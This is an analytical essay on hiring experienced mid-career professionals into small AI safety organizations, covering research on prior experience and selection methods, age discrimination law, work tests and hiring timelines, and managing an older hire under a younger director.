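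Both figures are guesses about the EA movement as a whole, and they aren't independent, because Barnes was responding to gergo. They are compatible if senior posts make up between a sixth and a half of all jobs. In that case, closing 80 percent of senior and 20 percent of junior hires would put the overall closed share between 30 and 50 percent. As a job board manager, Barnes sees a great many advertised vacancies but has to infer the rest from conversations.

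If Barnes is even roughly right, experienced applicants never hear about most of the posts that match their level and look overqualified for most of the posts they can apply for. gergo attributes the closed rounds to the staff time that open ones take and to managers thinking they already know most of the eligible people. This belief is probably wrong for a post that needs ten years in finance, because a network of people around 30 contains few finance directors.

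Referrals are fast and give some protection against invented CVs, and the person making the referral has a reputation to lose. But referrals also pass on any blind spots the network has. An organization could keep some of the benefit by asking people outside its circle for referrals, such as its accountant, its lawyer or the board of another charity.

### Does experience elsewhere predict performance?

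So far this suggests that employers undervalue outside experience because they can't assess it. But perhaps they would be right to discount it even if they could.

The best evidence for discounting experience gained outside the field comes from *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019), which combined 81 samples of workers. Experience gained before joining the current employer had a correlation of 0.06 with job performance, across 44 samples and 11,785 people. The correlation was 0.11 with performance in training and 0.00 with leaving the job. Counting only experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised the correlation with job performance to just 0.07.

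A correlation of 0.06 is very small. If experience and performance both follow a bell curve, the more experienced of two randomly chosen hires would perform better about 52 percent of the time. Earlier research had found a moderate link, but as Van Iddekinge and his co-authors explain in a post for LSE Business Review, most of it had measured time in the current job, which an employer cannot use to choose between applicants.

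There are three reasons not to apply this figure directly to a head of operations. The jobs are different, to begin with. In an interview quoted by Topgrading's *Harvard Business Review is Wrong About Hiring* (2019), Van Iddekinge said that police officers and firefighters were the largest group, followed by sales and customer service staff. Some participants were managers, but none were senior executives. (Topgrading sells a method for hiring executives and was attacking the research, although its quotations are useful.)

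The measures were also crude. Most studies counted years, previous jobs or time with an employer, which don't measure how well someone did the work. The studies could also measure performance only among people employers had hired. An employer that normally wants experience will take someone without it only if they have other strengths, which makes experience look less useful than it is. The published correlations include statistical corrections, but these may not remove the problem entirely.

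In *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), a Florida State University press release about the research, Van Iddekinge said that employers should find better ways to measure experience, not that they should ignore it.

#### Habits that come with the skills

A weak overall correlation could mean that experience does nothing, or that it helps and hurts about equally. Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2008), in *Unpacking Prior Experience*, found signs of the second at the call centers of a large US insurance company. They analyzed 771 applicants, 197 of whom the company had hired. Data on the rejected applicants let them adjust for how the company chose people, which few studies of this kind can do. The company rated each employee's knowledge and skill in one assessment and their overall performance in another, on a six-point scale.

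People with more experience in the same occupation had higher skill ratings, and people with higher skill ratings performed better. But among employees with the same skill rating, those with more experience tended to get lower performance ratings. According to the study's coefficients, an employee with ten years in the occupation would score about 0.12 points higher on the performance scale than an employee with one year because of greater skill, and about 0.13 points lower for other reasons.

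Dokko and colleagues attribute the loss to habits learned at other companies. A manager told them about a claims adjuster hired from another insurer. When a customer complained that an appraiser was late, the adjuster gave the customer the appraiser's phone number. This was presumably normal service at his old company, but the new company charged higher prices for better service, and the manager thought the adjuster should have called the appraiser himself.

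Two further results support this explanation. The penalty was smaller for employees whose supervisors rated them as adaptable, and on the study's figures it roughly disappeared for those with the top rating. But supervisors who liked an employee may have rated them highly on both adaptability and performance. The penalty was also smaller for people who felt they fitted the company's culture, though that analysis included only 104 employees. The penalty did not clearly fade with time at the company.

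Dokko and colleagues estimated the total effect of experience at about zero (−0.03, with a standard error of 0.03), which is hard to reconcile with their description of the net effect as substantially positive. Recent hires with more experience did have clearly higher skill ratings, but among long-serving employees experience made almost no difference. Van Iddekinge and colleagues likewise found that experience predicted performance somewhat better when people first started a job, and the Keller Center's *What to Look for in Your Next Sales Hire* reports that experienced salespeople began at a higher level but then improved more slowly. Experience may therefore mostly give an employer a faster start, which is quite useful to a group that needs working payroll next month and ten new people within a year.

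The employees in the insurance study also had an average of about eight years of experience in unrelated occupations, which neither helped nor hurt. Existing employees had referred 60 percent of the hires. The referred hires' performance ratings were only 0.12 points higher, with a standard error of 0.11, so the data don't show that referrals brought in better people.

Again, these were frontline jobs, and the employees had on average only two years of earlier experience in the occupation. Dokko and colleagues suggest that old habits might hinder managers and professionals less because they have more control over how they work. A head of operations who prefers a certain approval process can introduce it, which removes the mismatch for the newcomer but may create one for everyone else.

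#### Stars, football managers and chief executives

There is less research on more senior or specialized people, but it is more relevant here. In *Can They Take it With Them?*, Groysberg and Nanda (2004) followed analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996 and found that when star analysts changed employers, their performance dropped at once and stayed lower for at least five years. In the later journal version, the drop was largest for stars who moved to less capable firms or moved without their teams. Stars who moved between equally capable firms performed worse for two years, while those who joined a more capable firm or brought colleagues along showed no significant decline.

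Some decline was likely anyway, because people tend to do less well after an exceptional run. But if that were the whole explanation, everyone who moved should have declined. The pattern suggests that part of the analysts' apparent talent came from the colleagues, data and systems at their old employer.

An experienced hire in AI safety usually moves alone to a smaller organization with less support, and the analysts who made that kind of move did worst. But the analysts were stars, and a star whose performance drops may still be better than the alternatives. How much a person loses also depends on the work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Stars Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* contrasts retail brokers, who can move fairly easily, with salespeople who serve large institutions and more often work in teams. A policy researcher who writes alone is more like the broker, while an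 operations director with a staff of twelve is more like the institutional salesperson.

Desai (2023), in *Experience as a Double-Edged Sword*, studied football managers in the English Premier League from 1996 to 2019, where results are public every week. Performance was U-shaped in experience, with novices and very experienced managers doing well and those in between doing worse, particularly if their earlier experience closely resembled the new job. Desai's explanation is that people with a moderate amount of experience trust it too much, while those with a great deal have real expertise to rely on. But clubs dismiss unsuccessful managers and often don't hire them again, so the very experienced ones are partly those who were good from the start, and the result isn't necessarily good news for people with thirty-year careers.

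Harvard Business Review's *Why Rookie CEOs Outperform* describes a consultancy's research in which first-time chief executives asked more about what was different in their new companies instead of repeating what had worked before. The researchers concluded that boards should treat experienced candidates as differently qualified, not automatically better.

These studies give employers good reason to stop judging candidates by their years of experience, but much less reason to ignore what candidates did in those years, which hardly any of the studies measured. The findings also apply to candidates from within the field. If an organization discounts ten years at a charity because experience predicts little, it has no obvious reason to be impressed by three years at another AI safety group unless it knows what the person achieved there.

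### Is it ageism?

Some people think the real obstacle is age. In the discussion under gergo's article, Geoffrey Miller wrote that many young people are biased against older ones and assume they are closed-minded, unable to learn and hard to work with. He said he had encountered this often in EA. He also thought that showing value alignment meant signaling left-leaning politics and atheism, and that these have no logical connection to AI safety.

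Patrick Gruban, himself 50, replied that he couldn't relate to this. He had needed to learn the subject and how people his colleagues' age communicate, but this had felt much like any other change of field. He found people receptive to his ideas if he was open to theirs. On politics, he thought AI safety nonprofits leaned less to the left than other nonprofits, and it had taken him a while to realize that being the only person in the room with a different view didn't mean he was unwelcome.

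Miller and Gruban partly agree. In an earlier comment, Miller described ageism in EA as fairly common but perhaps only mild to moderate. Gruban accepts that organizations unaware of their own biases sometimes hire people very like their founders or fail to integrate experienced professionals. Gruban also found work in the field, so he is less likely to have experienced the worst of it, while Miller's comment gives no specific case that could be checked.

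Rejections alone don't show age bias. Older applicants from other careers usually have less context than younger ones from university groups, so an employer that screens for context will reject more older people even if it never considers age, and the applicants can't tell the difference. A fair test would send employers applications that differ in little except the graduation date, but nobody appears to have tried this in AI safety. Existing testimony does show that some people in the field hold the stereotype openly, as in gergo's remark about persuading older people.

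### What the law forbids

Rejecting a 52-year-old applicant on the assumption that older people don't change their minds may also be illegal, depending on the country and, in the United States, on the size of the organization.

The main US federal statute is the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967. It forbids employers to refuse to hire people because of their age and generally rules out advertisements that ask for "recent college graduates" or use similar phrases. It protects only people aged 40 or over, and covers private employers only if they have at least 20 employees in 20 or more weeks of the current or previous year. Most of the organizations McAleese counted are much smaller. State laws often cover more employers. California's applies from five employees, and New York's applies to employers of any size. If the invented research group with 15 staff were in Berkeley, state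 law would already cover it, and federal law would also apply as it grew toward 25.

Federal law also separates age from experience. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an employer who acts on a worker's years of service is not necessarily acting on age, even though the two usually go together. *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019) is closer to the situation here. A 58-year-old lawyer applied for a job that asked for at least three and no more than seven years of experience. A federal appeals court ruled that outside applicants cannot use the Age Discrimination in Employment Act to challenge a neutral rule merely because it excludes more older people. They can still sue if the employer used the rule to disguise a choice based on age.

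In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects people of every age and covers employers of any size; Northern Ireland has separate regulations. The Act forbids direct discrimination, such as rejecting someone for being too old, and indirect discrimination, which means applying a neutral requirement that puts an age group at a disadvantage. An employer can defend either kind by showing that it was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Employers cannot use this defense for direct discrimination based on most other characteristics, such as race.

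The European Union's Employment Equality Directive of 2000 requires member states to prohibit both kinds of age discrimination in hiring, again without an exemption for small employers. Member states may allow different treatment by age if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary, and the directive mentions minimum experience requirements as a possible example. National laws set the details and the penalties.

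The rules on indirect discrimination matter most for AI safety employers, because few would set an explicit age limit. Hardly anyone over 45 could meet a requirement to have belonged to a university AI safety group, because such groups barely existed when they were students. An employer in London or Berlin that insisted on this might have to justify it. Requiring fifteen years of experience creates a similar risk of discriminating against young applicants. Van Iddekinge and his co-authors warn in the LSE post that experience requirements are hard to defend legally if they exclude women, racial minorities or disabled people, because experience is so weakly linked to performance. The same reasoning presumably applies to age. It is safer for employers to ask for the ability that the membership or years of experience are meant to indicate.

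### Reading one outside CV

The health charity's operations director has now applied to the invented group. Her CV lists seven years at the charity. Before that she spent six years in compliance at a hospital group, and before that four years as office manager of a hospice with 20 staff.

When a candidate has held a senior job in an unrelated sector, a careful reader looks for decisions in that job that resemble those in the new role, and for signs of who made them.

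| Line on the CV | What it may resemble | Evidence to request | Question for a referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Supported growth from 70 to 120 staff in four years" | Recruiting ten people in a year | A job description and scoring sheet that she wrote, without names | Who designed the hiring process, and what went wrong with it? |
| "Oversaw move to new payroll provider" | The same task on a smaller scale | The plan or checklist for the change | What happened on the first payday, and who fixed it? |
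| "Led a team of twelve" | Supervising the junior colleague, in part | An account of how she trained her least experienced employee | How often did she meet you, and what did you learn? |
| "Office manager, hospice" | Doing everything without specialist departments | A description of an ordinary week | What did she handle alone? |

The growth figure of 50 additional people in four years, or about twelve a year, is less relevant than it looks. The charity had a personnel team to do much of the work, and twelve newcomers among a hundred people disturb an organization less than ten among fifteen. "Oversaw" could mean that she compared the providers, tested the new system and stayed late on payday, or only that she signed the contract.

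The hospice job is the easiest to overlook because it is the oldest and least impressive on her résumé. But it is also the only one she did without much support, and the research on star analysts suggests that people lose support when they change jobs. If she enjoyed the hospice job and can still describe how she did it, that should count for more than the size of her current budget.

Some readers will worry that six years in compliance have made her rigid. The group can ask which rule she abolished, and which of her charity's procedures she would not bring to an organization of 15 people. An answer such as "we needed three signatures for every purchase, and you need one" shows that she can tell which procedures are necessary and which are just habit. If she can't name any she would drop, that is a more useful warning than her background in compliance.

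None of this shows whether she cares about AI risk, and the directors should ask her about that separately. They can infer little from the lack of an AI safety employer on her CV, since the tasks she would take over in the first months need little context. In Linnik and Ismaili's first study, an interviewee with extensive hiring experience considered nonprofit work the strongest signal for operations posts, because nonprofits have different funding cycles and legal obligations from companies, and on that view her background is an advantage.

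The group should get references from a former manager, someone who reported to her and a doctor who had to use her systems. The doctor may be the most informative, because doctors, like researchers, are highly trained and often resent paperwork. Topgrading recommends that candidates arrange the calls with former managers themselves, which saves time and lets them avoid alerting their current employer too soon.

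Referees chosen by the candidate will nearly always praise her, so it helps to ask them what happened before asking what they think of her. What did the payroll system look like when she arrived, and what did it look like a year later? When did she last change her mind because a colleague disagreed? What stopped working when she was away? The answers may show that her deputy chose the payroll provider and that the personnel manager ran the recruitment. In that case, she has supervised the work she would have to do herself in the new job, and the group might want to contact the deputy about the job too.

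## Work tests, interviews and long hiring processes

If the charity's operations director passes the first CV screening, she will probably have to take a work test before she speaks to anyone. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) notes that most workplaces would interview her next instead. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety work, and many organizations in the field have adopted its ideas about good reasoning. Its usual process starts with an application form and an initial screening. Candidates then take one or two paid work tests, which staff mostly grade without knowing who took them, before interviews, reference checks and an offer.

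Other employers add or remove steps. Some require a work trial before making an offer, while the AI governance institute GovAI lists only a written application, a paid remote test, and an interview with reference checks in its *Hiring Specialist* advertisement. Still, 80,000 Hours' *High-impact roles hire differently. Here's what you need to know* warns that the typical process is longer than in most of the private sector and the employer may never have hired for the post before.

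The application form screens out people who plainly don't fit. Work tests show what a candidate can produce, and interviews give some idea of how they reason and why they want the job. A trial adds evidence about how they work with the team. Referees have seen years of ordinary behavior that an employer can't observe in a few hours.

### Inside a published work test

Few employers publish their tests, since future candidates could prepare answers. Hume describes an exception from Anthropic in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. The company is far larger than a typical AI safety organization, but the design problems are similar.

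In late 2023 Anthropic needed performance engineers, who make programs run faster on specialized chips. A Twitter post attracted more promising candidates than the team could interview, so Hume spent two weeks building a take-home test. Candidates received a simulated chip that could do many things at once and a slow program that did only one thing at a time. They had to rewrite the program to finish in as few steps as possible. They worked at home with their own tools for up to four hours and could use AI.

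Hume wanted the test to resemble the job and to give people many separate chances to do well, so that missing one insight wouldn't ruin their result. It included more work than even strong candidates could finish. It required no specialist knowledge, because Hume thought people with good fundamentals could learn the details later. About 1,000 people took it over the next year and a half, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study. Hume considers the test predictive, but this is an insider's judgment about people the company hired, and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done.

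Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit, so Hume wrote a harder version. Hume also cut the limit to two hours because finding a free four-hour slot was delaying candidates by weeks. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human two-hour score on the new version. The third version consists of strange programming puzzles designed to look unlike anything in a model's training data. The puzzles don't resemble the job either, and Hume regretted that loss of realism.

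Defeating AI this way particularly disadvantages experienced hires, because a new puzzle gives them little chance to use what they have learned. Mieux Donner, a French fundraising organization with the equivalent of about two full-time staff, describes an alternative in *From job posting to hire*. It ran its questions through leading AI models before its 2026 hiring round, and set its scoring so that a typical ChatGPT answer earned about 5 out of 10 and candidates had to add something better. This allows realistic tasks, but the employer has to repeat the check whenever models improve.

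### Eight stages in eight months

A senior professional told Linnik and Ismaili about an eight-stage, eight-month hiring process for a job managing a small team. It included two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with the organization's leaders and a work trial. The candidate would have faced a less demanding process for a higher-level job in another industry.

This is the longest process the two researchers report, so it shouldn't be taken as a normal wait. Other interviewees had milder problems. One spent weeks on applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know what they had submitted. The same person found forms that were estimated to take half an hour but contained several essay questions. Another pointed out that multi-day in-person tests are difficult for anyone who needs a visa or already has a job.

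In one account, an employer advertised a role emphasizing one set of skills but used a test built around another. Employers can easily make this mistake by choosing a test because it is easy to grade. For example, an organization that wants someone to manage people may set a spreadsheet exercise, which will rank candidates accurately on a skill that hardly matters for the role.

Eight accounts described interviewers who were still learning how to assess the work they were hiring for. Some relied heavily on AI-generated questions, and some were early in their own careers. An organization hiring its first head of operations can't entirely avoid this, since nobody there has done the job. For example, if an interviewer asked the charity director how she would choose a new payroll system, she might say she would keep the old one until the group had finished recruiting. Someone who has moved a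 payroll during rapid hiring would consider this a good answer, but a researcher working from AI-generated questions may find it unambitious.

The group could ask an operations director from another charity to comment on the questions and join the final interview, which would take perhaps two hours. That person could tell the group's directors which answers were ordinary and which were impressive.

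### Why employers test so much

An employer with 670 applications for one post has to narrow them down, and written applications have become less useful for this. At Mieux Donner, about one in six of 424 applications showed signs of unedited AI text, although fewer than 2 percent were purely AI-generated. Scores on the written application had almost no correlation with scores on the practical exercises. People with the worst applications never reached the exercises, which would weaken any correlation, but the result is still a reason not to trust a polished form. The applicants who couldn't discuss their own CVs, and those with strong operations backgrounds who did poorly in work trials, give employers more reason to want to watch people work.

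They also fear hiring the wrong person. In a group of 15, one bad manager can affect everyone, and firing someone is slow and unpleasant. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that a test might take a candidate five hours and that grading a full round can take a week, but says it would sometimes rather lose a candidate than hire without good information. It also thinks the tests help candidates, because some withdraw once they see what the work is like. The 80,000 Hours article describes how its writer withdrew from one hiring process. An hour into a five-hour editing test, he had a headache and a growing sense of dread, so he closed the test and apologized to the hiring manager.

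These are good reasons to use a work test, but much weaker reasons to have eight stages. Mieux Donner hired three people from 424 applications using four steps, which took about six hours for a candidate who completed them all. It spent about 160 staff hours on the round, including 100 reviewing candidates. It calls the long practical task its real filter because only 27 of 163 people passed. But Mieux Donner set the pass mark, so the low pass rate isn't evidence that the right 27 people passed, and it has not reported how well the three hires perform.

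### How well the methods predict performance

Psychologists measure the usefulness of a selection method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recalculated validity estimates from earlier reviews. Most fell by 0.10 to 0.20, and structured interviews had the highest validity. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on a scale they agreed on in advance.

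The practical value of a method depends on its validity and on how selective the employer can be:

expected performance gain = validity × average standardized score of the people selected

A standardized score is the number of standard deviations a candidate is above or below average. If performance rises in a straight line with test scores, a candidate one standard deviation above average on a test with a validity of 0.33 should perform, on average, 0.33 standard deviations better than a candidate picked at random.

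Suppose an employer tests 20 candidates and hires the top scorer. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest score will be about 1.87 standard deviations above average. Multiplying this by each validity gives the expected gain.

| Method | Revised validity | Expected gain from hiring the best of 20, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.75 |
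| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.35 |

A person hired using a work sample would perform, on average, at about the 73rd percentile of candidates, compared with the 78th for a structured interview. Both are well worth using, but neither comes close to reliably identifying the best candidate.

The revised figures are controversial. As in the research on work experience, most studies cover only people who were hired. Their test scores tend to vary less than applicants' scores, which lowers the correlation, so earlier reviews corrected it upward. Sackett and his co-authors argued that the reviews had overcorrected, mainly because many of the studies had tested existing employees, whose scores often vary almost as much as applicants' scores. Critics reply that dropping the correction depends on too many subjective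 decisions and makes the estimates too low, particularly for mental ability. They consider it premature to downgrade mental ability tests.

An AI safety employer doesn't need to settle this. Structured interviews did well under the old method too. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) urges employers to consider both average results and how much results vary between studies. A badly designed structured interview may be worse than a good work test. The work samples in this research were also often hands-on tasks for people who already knew the trade, which are fairly different from writing a strategy memo at home.

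The formula is most useful for deciding when to stop testing. Suppose interview scores and work test scores correlate at 0.3. Using both would raise the validity from 0.42 to about 0.47 and the gain from 0.78 to 0.88 standard deviations. The second method adds only 0.10 because it measures some of the same things as the first, and a third or fourth method would probably add less.

Making a test longer has a similar problem. If a two-hour work test has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that a second version would produce similar but not identical rankings, doubling its length would raise its validity from 0.33 to about 0.36. That benefit disappears if six of the 20 candidates refuse to take the longer test, even if those six are no better than the rest. Fewer refusals would be enough to cancel the benefit if they came from candidates with demanding jobs and other offers.

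Delaying a hire can cost an employer far more than a slightly better choice of candidate would gain. Personnel researchers often value one standard deviation of performance at roughly 40 percent of salary, so an improvement of 0.10 standard deviations would be worth 4 percent of salary a year, or 12 percent over three years. If the work is worth twice what the employer pays for it, leaving the post empty for six more months loses a net 50 percent of a year's salary. These inputs are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of four to change the conclusion. The calculation leaves out the rare disastrous hire, which is what many employers fear most, but references and a probation period seem better protection against that than a second work test.

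### Do time limits favor the young?

Patrick Gruban objected that timed trials favor quick reasoning over accumulated knowledge. Laboratory research supports the premise that the two peak at different ages. Hartshorne and Germine (2015), in *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?*, analyzed results from 48,537 online participants along with data from standard intelligence and memory tests. Some abilities peaked around the end of high school, and others not until people were in their forties or later. Processing speed was among the earliest to peak and vocabulary among the latest.

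In *Mental speed is high until age 60*, however, Von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022) concluded from data on more than a million people that responses slow down from the twenties onward mainly because people become more cautious and take longer over steps such as pressing the key. The speed of the decision itself hardly fell before 60. A careful 50-year-old still loses time on a timed test.

These laboratory tasks take seconds, while a work test takes hours, so the findings don't apply directly. In a two-hour test, someone who has written twenty budgets can save a lot of time by knowing where the mistakes usually are. The size of any age penalty probably depends on the test. It should be largest for abstract puzzles with a strict time limit, and it could vanish or reverse when knowledge of the job helps.

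If tests do penalize older candidates, employers have little reason to want that. *The Relationship of Age to Ten Dimensions of Job Performance* (Ng and Feldman, 2008) reviewed earlier studies and found that age was largely unrelated to how well people performed their core tasks. A test that ranks older people lower for a job they would do equally well is less accurate.

There is little evidence from the field itself. In Michaels's survey of 91 job seekers, 11 mentions of barriers concerned age, split almost evenly between feeling too old and feeling too young. No employer appears to have published work test scores by age. One candidate at Mieux Donner scored almost all 9s out of 10 on the practical tasks but close to zero on separate personality and problem-solving tests, which left the total just below the pass mark. Mieux Donner let the candidate through and is still not certain that this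 was right. The candidate's age is unknown, but anyone who would do the job well but does poorly on problem-solving tests risks falling below the pass mark in the same way.

An employer can reduce the pressure by sending background documents a day early and timing only the writing. Hume first chose a four-hour limit because candidates wanted less risk of running out of time if they got stuck. The later two-hour limit was easier to schedule but gave people less time to recover from a bad start.

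### The hours applicants spend

Linnik and Ismaili illustrate how much time applicants can spend on a single hiring round. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for a post, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and the people who don't get the job account for 1,996 of them. Even if 90 percent of the applications are AI-generated and took almost no effort, the other 50 people spend 200 hours, or five full working weeks.

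Most employers reject the majority of applicants after the form, whereas the sum assumes that everyone spends the full four hours. In a staged version, 500 people might spend half an hour on a form, 50 take a two-hour test, ten spend three hours on interviews and three complete an eight-hour trial. The total is then 250 + 100 + 30 + 24 = 404 hours, more than half of it spent on the form. If the form contains essay questions and takes two hours, the total rises to 1,154. This is a realistic worry, since five interviewees said that applications often take much longer than employers estimate.

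Shortening the application form saves applicants as a group the most time. Work tests and trials matter more than the form to each serious candidate, and experienced people with jobs and families may drop out during them.

Time spent on unsuccessful applications isn't always wasted, because most organizations of this kind pass good candidates on to each other, according to 80,000 Hours. The article's author got a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism after Coefficient Giving rejected him and referred him there. Such referrals help people who reach the late stages, but not the hundreds rejected after the application form.

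### Feedback after a rejection

Rejected candidates often can't tell whether they lacked a skill, explained themselves badly or applied at the wrong time. Seven of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees saw better feedback as one of the field's biggest opportunities. The job seekers Michaels interviewed also complained about feedback, and those who did get comments often learned little because the comments were mostly praise.

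Employers understandably hesitate to explain rejections. A careless explanation can start an argument or even a legal claim, and the honest reason may be that three people could have done the job and the employer had to pick one. But in Michaels's interviews, people tended to feel slightly hostile to employers who sent a standard email or nothing at all, and they appreciated a personal comment even if it wasn't much use. The most helpful feedback Michaels received was blunt. An organization that trains charity founders told her she hadn't been creative enough in her final interview, so she stopped considering that path and concentrated on finding a job.

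Mieux Donner found that a personal rejection took at most a minute longer than a generic one, because it had scored each exercise against written standards. Over the whole round, personal rejections took four to six hours more than not replying at all. About half of the rejected candidates wrote back, and only two of the replies were negative. An organization with thousands of applicants could save time by instead sharing a summary of common weaknesses at each stage, which at least one organization in Linnik and Ismaili's interviews has tried.

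Feedback from candidates to organizations is harder to get. One candidate held back criticism because the organization might later act as a reference and was in close contact with other possible employers. Someone outside the hiring team could collect such comments and pass them on without names.

### Shortening the eight-stage process

The candidate whose hiring process took eight months didn't list every stage, but a version for the invented research group, with 200 applicants, might look like this.

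| Stage | People | Hours for each candidate | Staff hours per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form with essay questions | 200 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Screening call | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First work test | 20 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Interview with the manager | 10 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Second work test | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Interviews with leaders | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Two-day work trial | 2 | 16 | 10 |
| References | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A finalist spends 29 hours on the hiring process, all applicants together spend 356, and the staff spend 106. The group could replace it with a five-step process and aim to finish within six weeks of the closing date.

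| Stage | People | Hours for each candidate | Staff hours per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV and two short questions | 200 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Call with the future manager | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paid two-hour task, then a discussion of it | 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Structured interview, including past work | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Paid half-day with the team, and references | 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

A finalist now spends 10.5 hours, all applicants together spend 154 and the staff spend 72. Designing the questions and the task takes extra time in either version. The weakest point is the first cut, from 200 people to 20, because it depends on the kind of CV reading that often goes wrong for outsiders. The directors should give some of the hours they save to the applications they find hardest to interpret.

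The early call with the director who will make the decision lets a senior candidate find out what authority the post carries before she spends an evening on a test. The danger is that the director may favor people they like. Unstructured chats predict performance poorly, so the director should use the call to answer questions and check for obvious obstacles such as salary or location, and shouldn't score it. The other director can then grade the tasks without seeing names.

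The task should match the level of the job. The group could send candidates a one-page budget and a list of current problems the day before, and ask for a plan to grow from 15 staff to 25, including what to leave undone. In the discussion afterward, a director might remove a fifth of the budget and ask how the plan would change. Sending documents in advance favors candidates with a free evening, and some will get help, but it is hard to discuss a plan someone else wrote. If the group is unsure about the level, it could follow Coefficient Giving, which has used one application for posts at three levels and planned to tell candidates which level they were being considered for when it invited them to a test. A candidate who expects the senior post may be upset to learn then that they are being considered for a junior one.

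A review of past work lets candidates use evidence they already have. In the discussion under Marais's post, the hiring manager Ben West doubted the common advice to write publicly. He thought applicants should show success at the work they want to be hired for, which usually isn't writing. When the group read the charity director's CV, it asked to see hiring documents, which would be that kind of evidence. But some of the best work is confidential or leaves no documents, so interviewers should accept a spoken account from someone who can't share files.

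Candidates with proven ability could start at a later stage of the hiring process. Coefficient Giving sometimes lets people skip stages because of their results on earlier tests. The invented group might let anyone who can document similar growth elsewhere go straight to the task, with the call optional. If the directors decide case by case, they will probably allow it mainly for people they know, so they should write the rule before applications open and apply it to strangers too. Everyone should still take the same task and interview.

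Shortening the two-day trial to half a day gives the organization less evidence about how a candidate works with others. This is probably still worthwhile if she would otherwise have to use up leave or tell her employer, and referees who worked with her for years can provide some of the missing evidence. If a longer test of fit is essential, a paid contract may suit some people better.

The new process will still fail if nobody has time to run it. Mieux Donner promised replies within one to two weeks but sometimes took nearly three, because the person reviewing applications was also running the organization. Some good candidates dropped out, mainly because they had found other jobs. Mieux Donner now recommends preparing all announcements and messages before opening a round and keeping applications open for only ten to fourteen days.

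### Advice for experienced candidates

Someone who hasn't taken a test in twenty years can lose marks for reasons unrelated to ability. 80,000 Hours reports that smart people exceed the word limit, forget to share the document or leave their name on a test that the grader is supposed to read blind. Spending the first few minutes on the instructions alone is worthwhile.

The employer may deliberately set a time limit that is too short for the task, to see what a candidate does first. She should finish the most important part, estimate figures that would take too long to work out exactly, and say that they are estimates. In a test of several hours, the last ten minutes are better spent checking the work than adding to it. If she doesn't finish, a short note on what she would do next is much better than a rushed final page.

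Experienced people may find showing their reasoning the hardest part, because they no longer notice many of the steps they take. "Keep the current payroll provider" could reflect a considered judgment or a lack of ideas. A grader can learn much more from an answer like "I would keep the current provider until the ten new people have started, because a change now risks late pay. I'm about 75 percent confident, and two more payroll errors this quarter would change my mind." Coefficient Giving's essay on reasoning transparency, which means explaining how you reached a conclusion and how sure you are, shows what many graders are looking for.

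If the instructions allow AI, the candidate's own contribution should still be obvious, because the employer can get the chatbot's answer without her. For example, she might use the chatbot to check a formula and then explain why the schedule it suggested wouldn't work in a group of 15.

Interviews in the field reward self-promotion less than many senior people are used to. Interviewers who ask "What do you think we're doing wrong?" want a real answer, and they may be suspicious of someone who agrees with everything. To answer well, a candidate needs to know what the organization does now. When Coefficient Giving was hiring an editor in 2025, several applicants praised its work in areas it hadn't funded since 2017, if ever.

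Candidates can also ask for a decision by a particular date. GovAI invites applicants to get in touch if they need one, and other employers may agree to do the same. Before taking a long test, candidates can reasonably ask how many people are still in the running, what steps remain and whether earlier work could replace part of the test. Mieux Donner told its finalists that their chance of an offer was 20 to 30 percent. Knowing those odds helps a candidate with a full-time job and children decide whether to give up a Saturday.

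## Reporting to a younger and less experienced manager

If the invented research group hires the charity's operations director, she will report to one of the group's two directors. Suppose she is 47 and he is 27. She has led a team of twelve. He joined the group after a research fellowship and has supervised three researchers.

Age is only one of the differences between her and the director. They also differ in management experience and knowledge of the subject, and these differences don't have to go together. A 50-year-old professor who has never written a performance review may be a worse manager for her than a 32-year-old who has run a department for five years. The director is younger than she is and has managed less, but he knows far more about AI safety, including which funders pay late and which research teams are likely to produce something useful. She is the expert on payroll, contracts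 and accounts.

The twenty-year age gap between the director and the experienced hire won't change, though they may stop noticing it. The director can learn to manage through practice and coaching. Who should defer on a substantive question depends on the question, and some decisions, such as how much cash to keep in the bank, require knowledge from both of them.

### How the field produces young managers

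Some young managers founded the organization. A person who starts a group with two friends at 24 may be managing 15 people at 29 without ever having had a manager. Others moved up from research. In Linnik and Ismaili's first study, interviewees described organizations that recruit research managers from past fellowship cohorts, and researchers who took over management because the organization had nobody from outside to do it. One interviewee described researchers who had become managers out of duty, not because the work suited them. They learned to lead people on the job, with external courses and AI tools.

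This history can affect how a manager treats an experienced newcomer. A reluctant manager may be glad to hand over recruitment and budgets, while a founder who built the budget spreadsheet himself may find that harder, even if he knows it needs replacing.

Young managers may also have abilities that the newcomer lacks. Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees disagreed about whether research managers need a background close to research. One thought that a strong project manager without one would struggle, and another thought that context takes only weeks to acquire and seniority matters more. If the first is right, some young managers can already do work that an experienced outsider would struggle to do.

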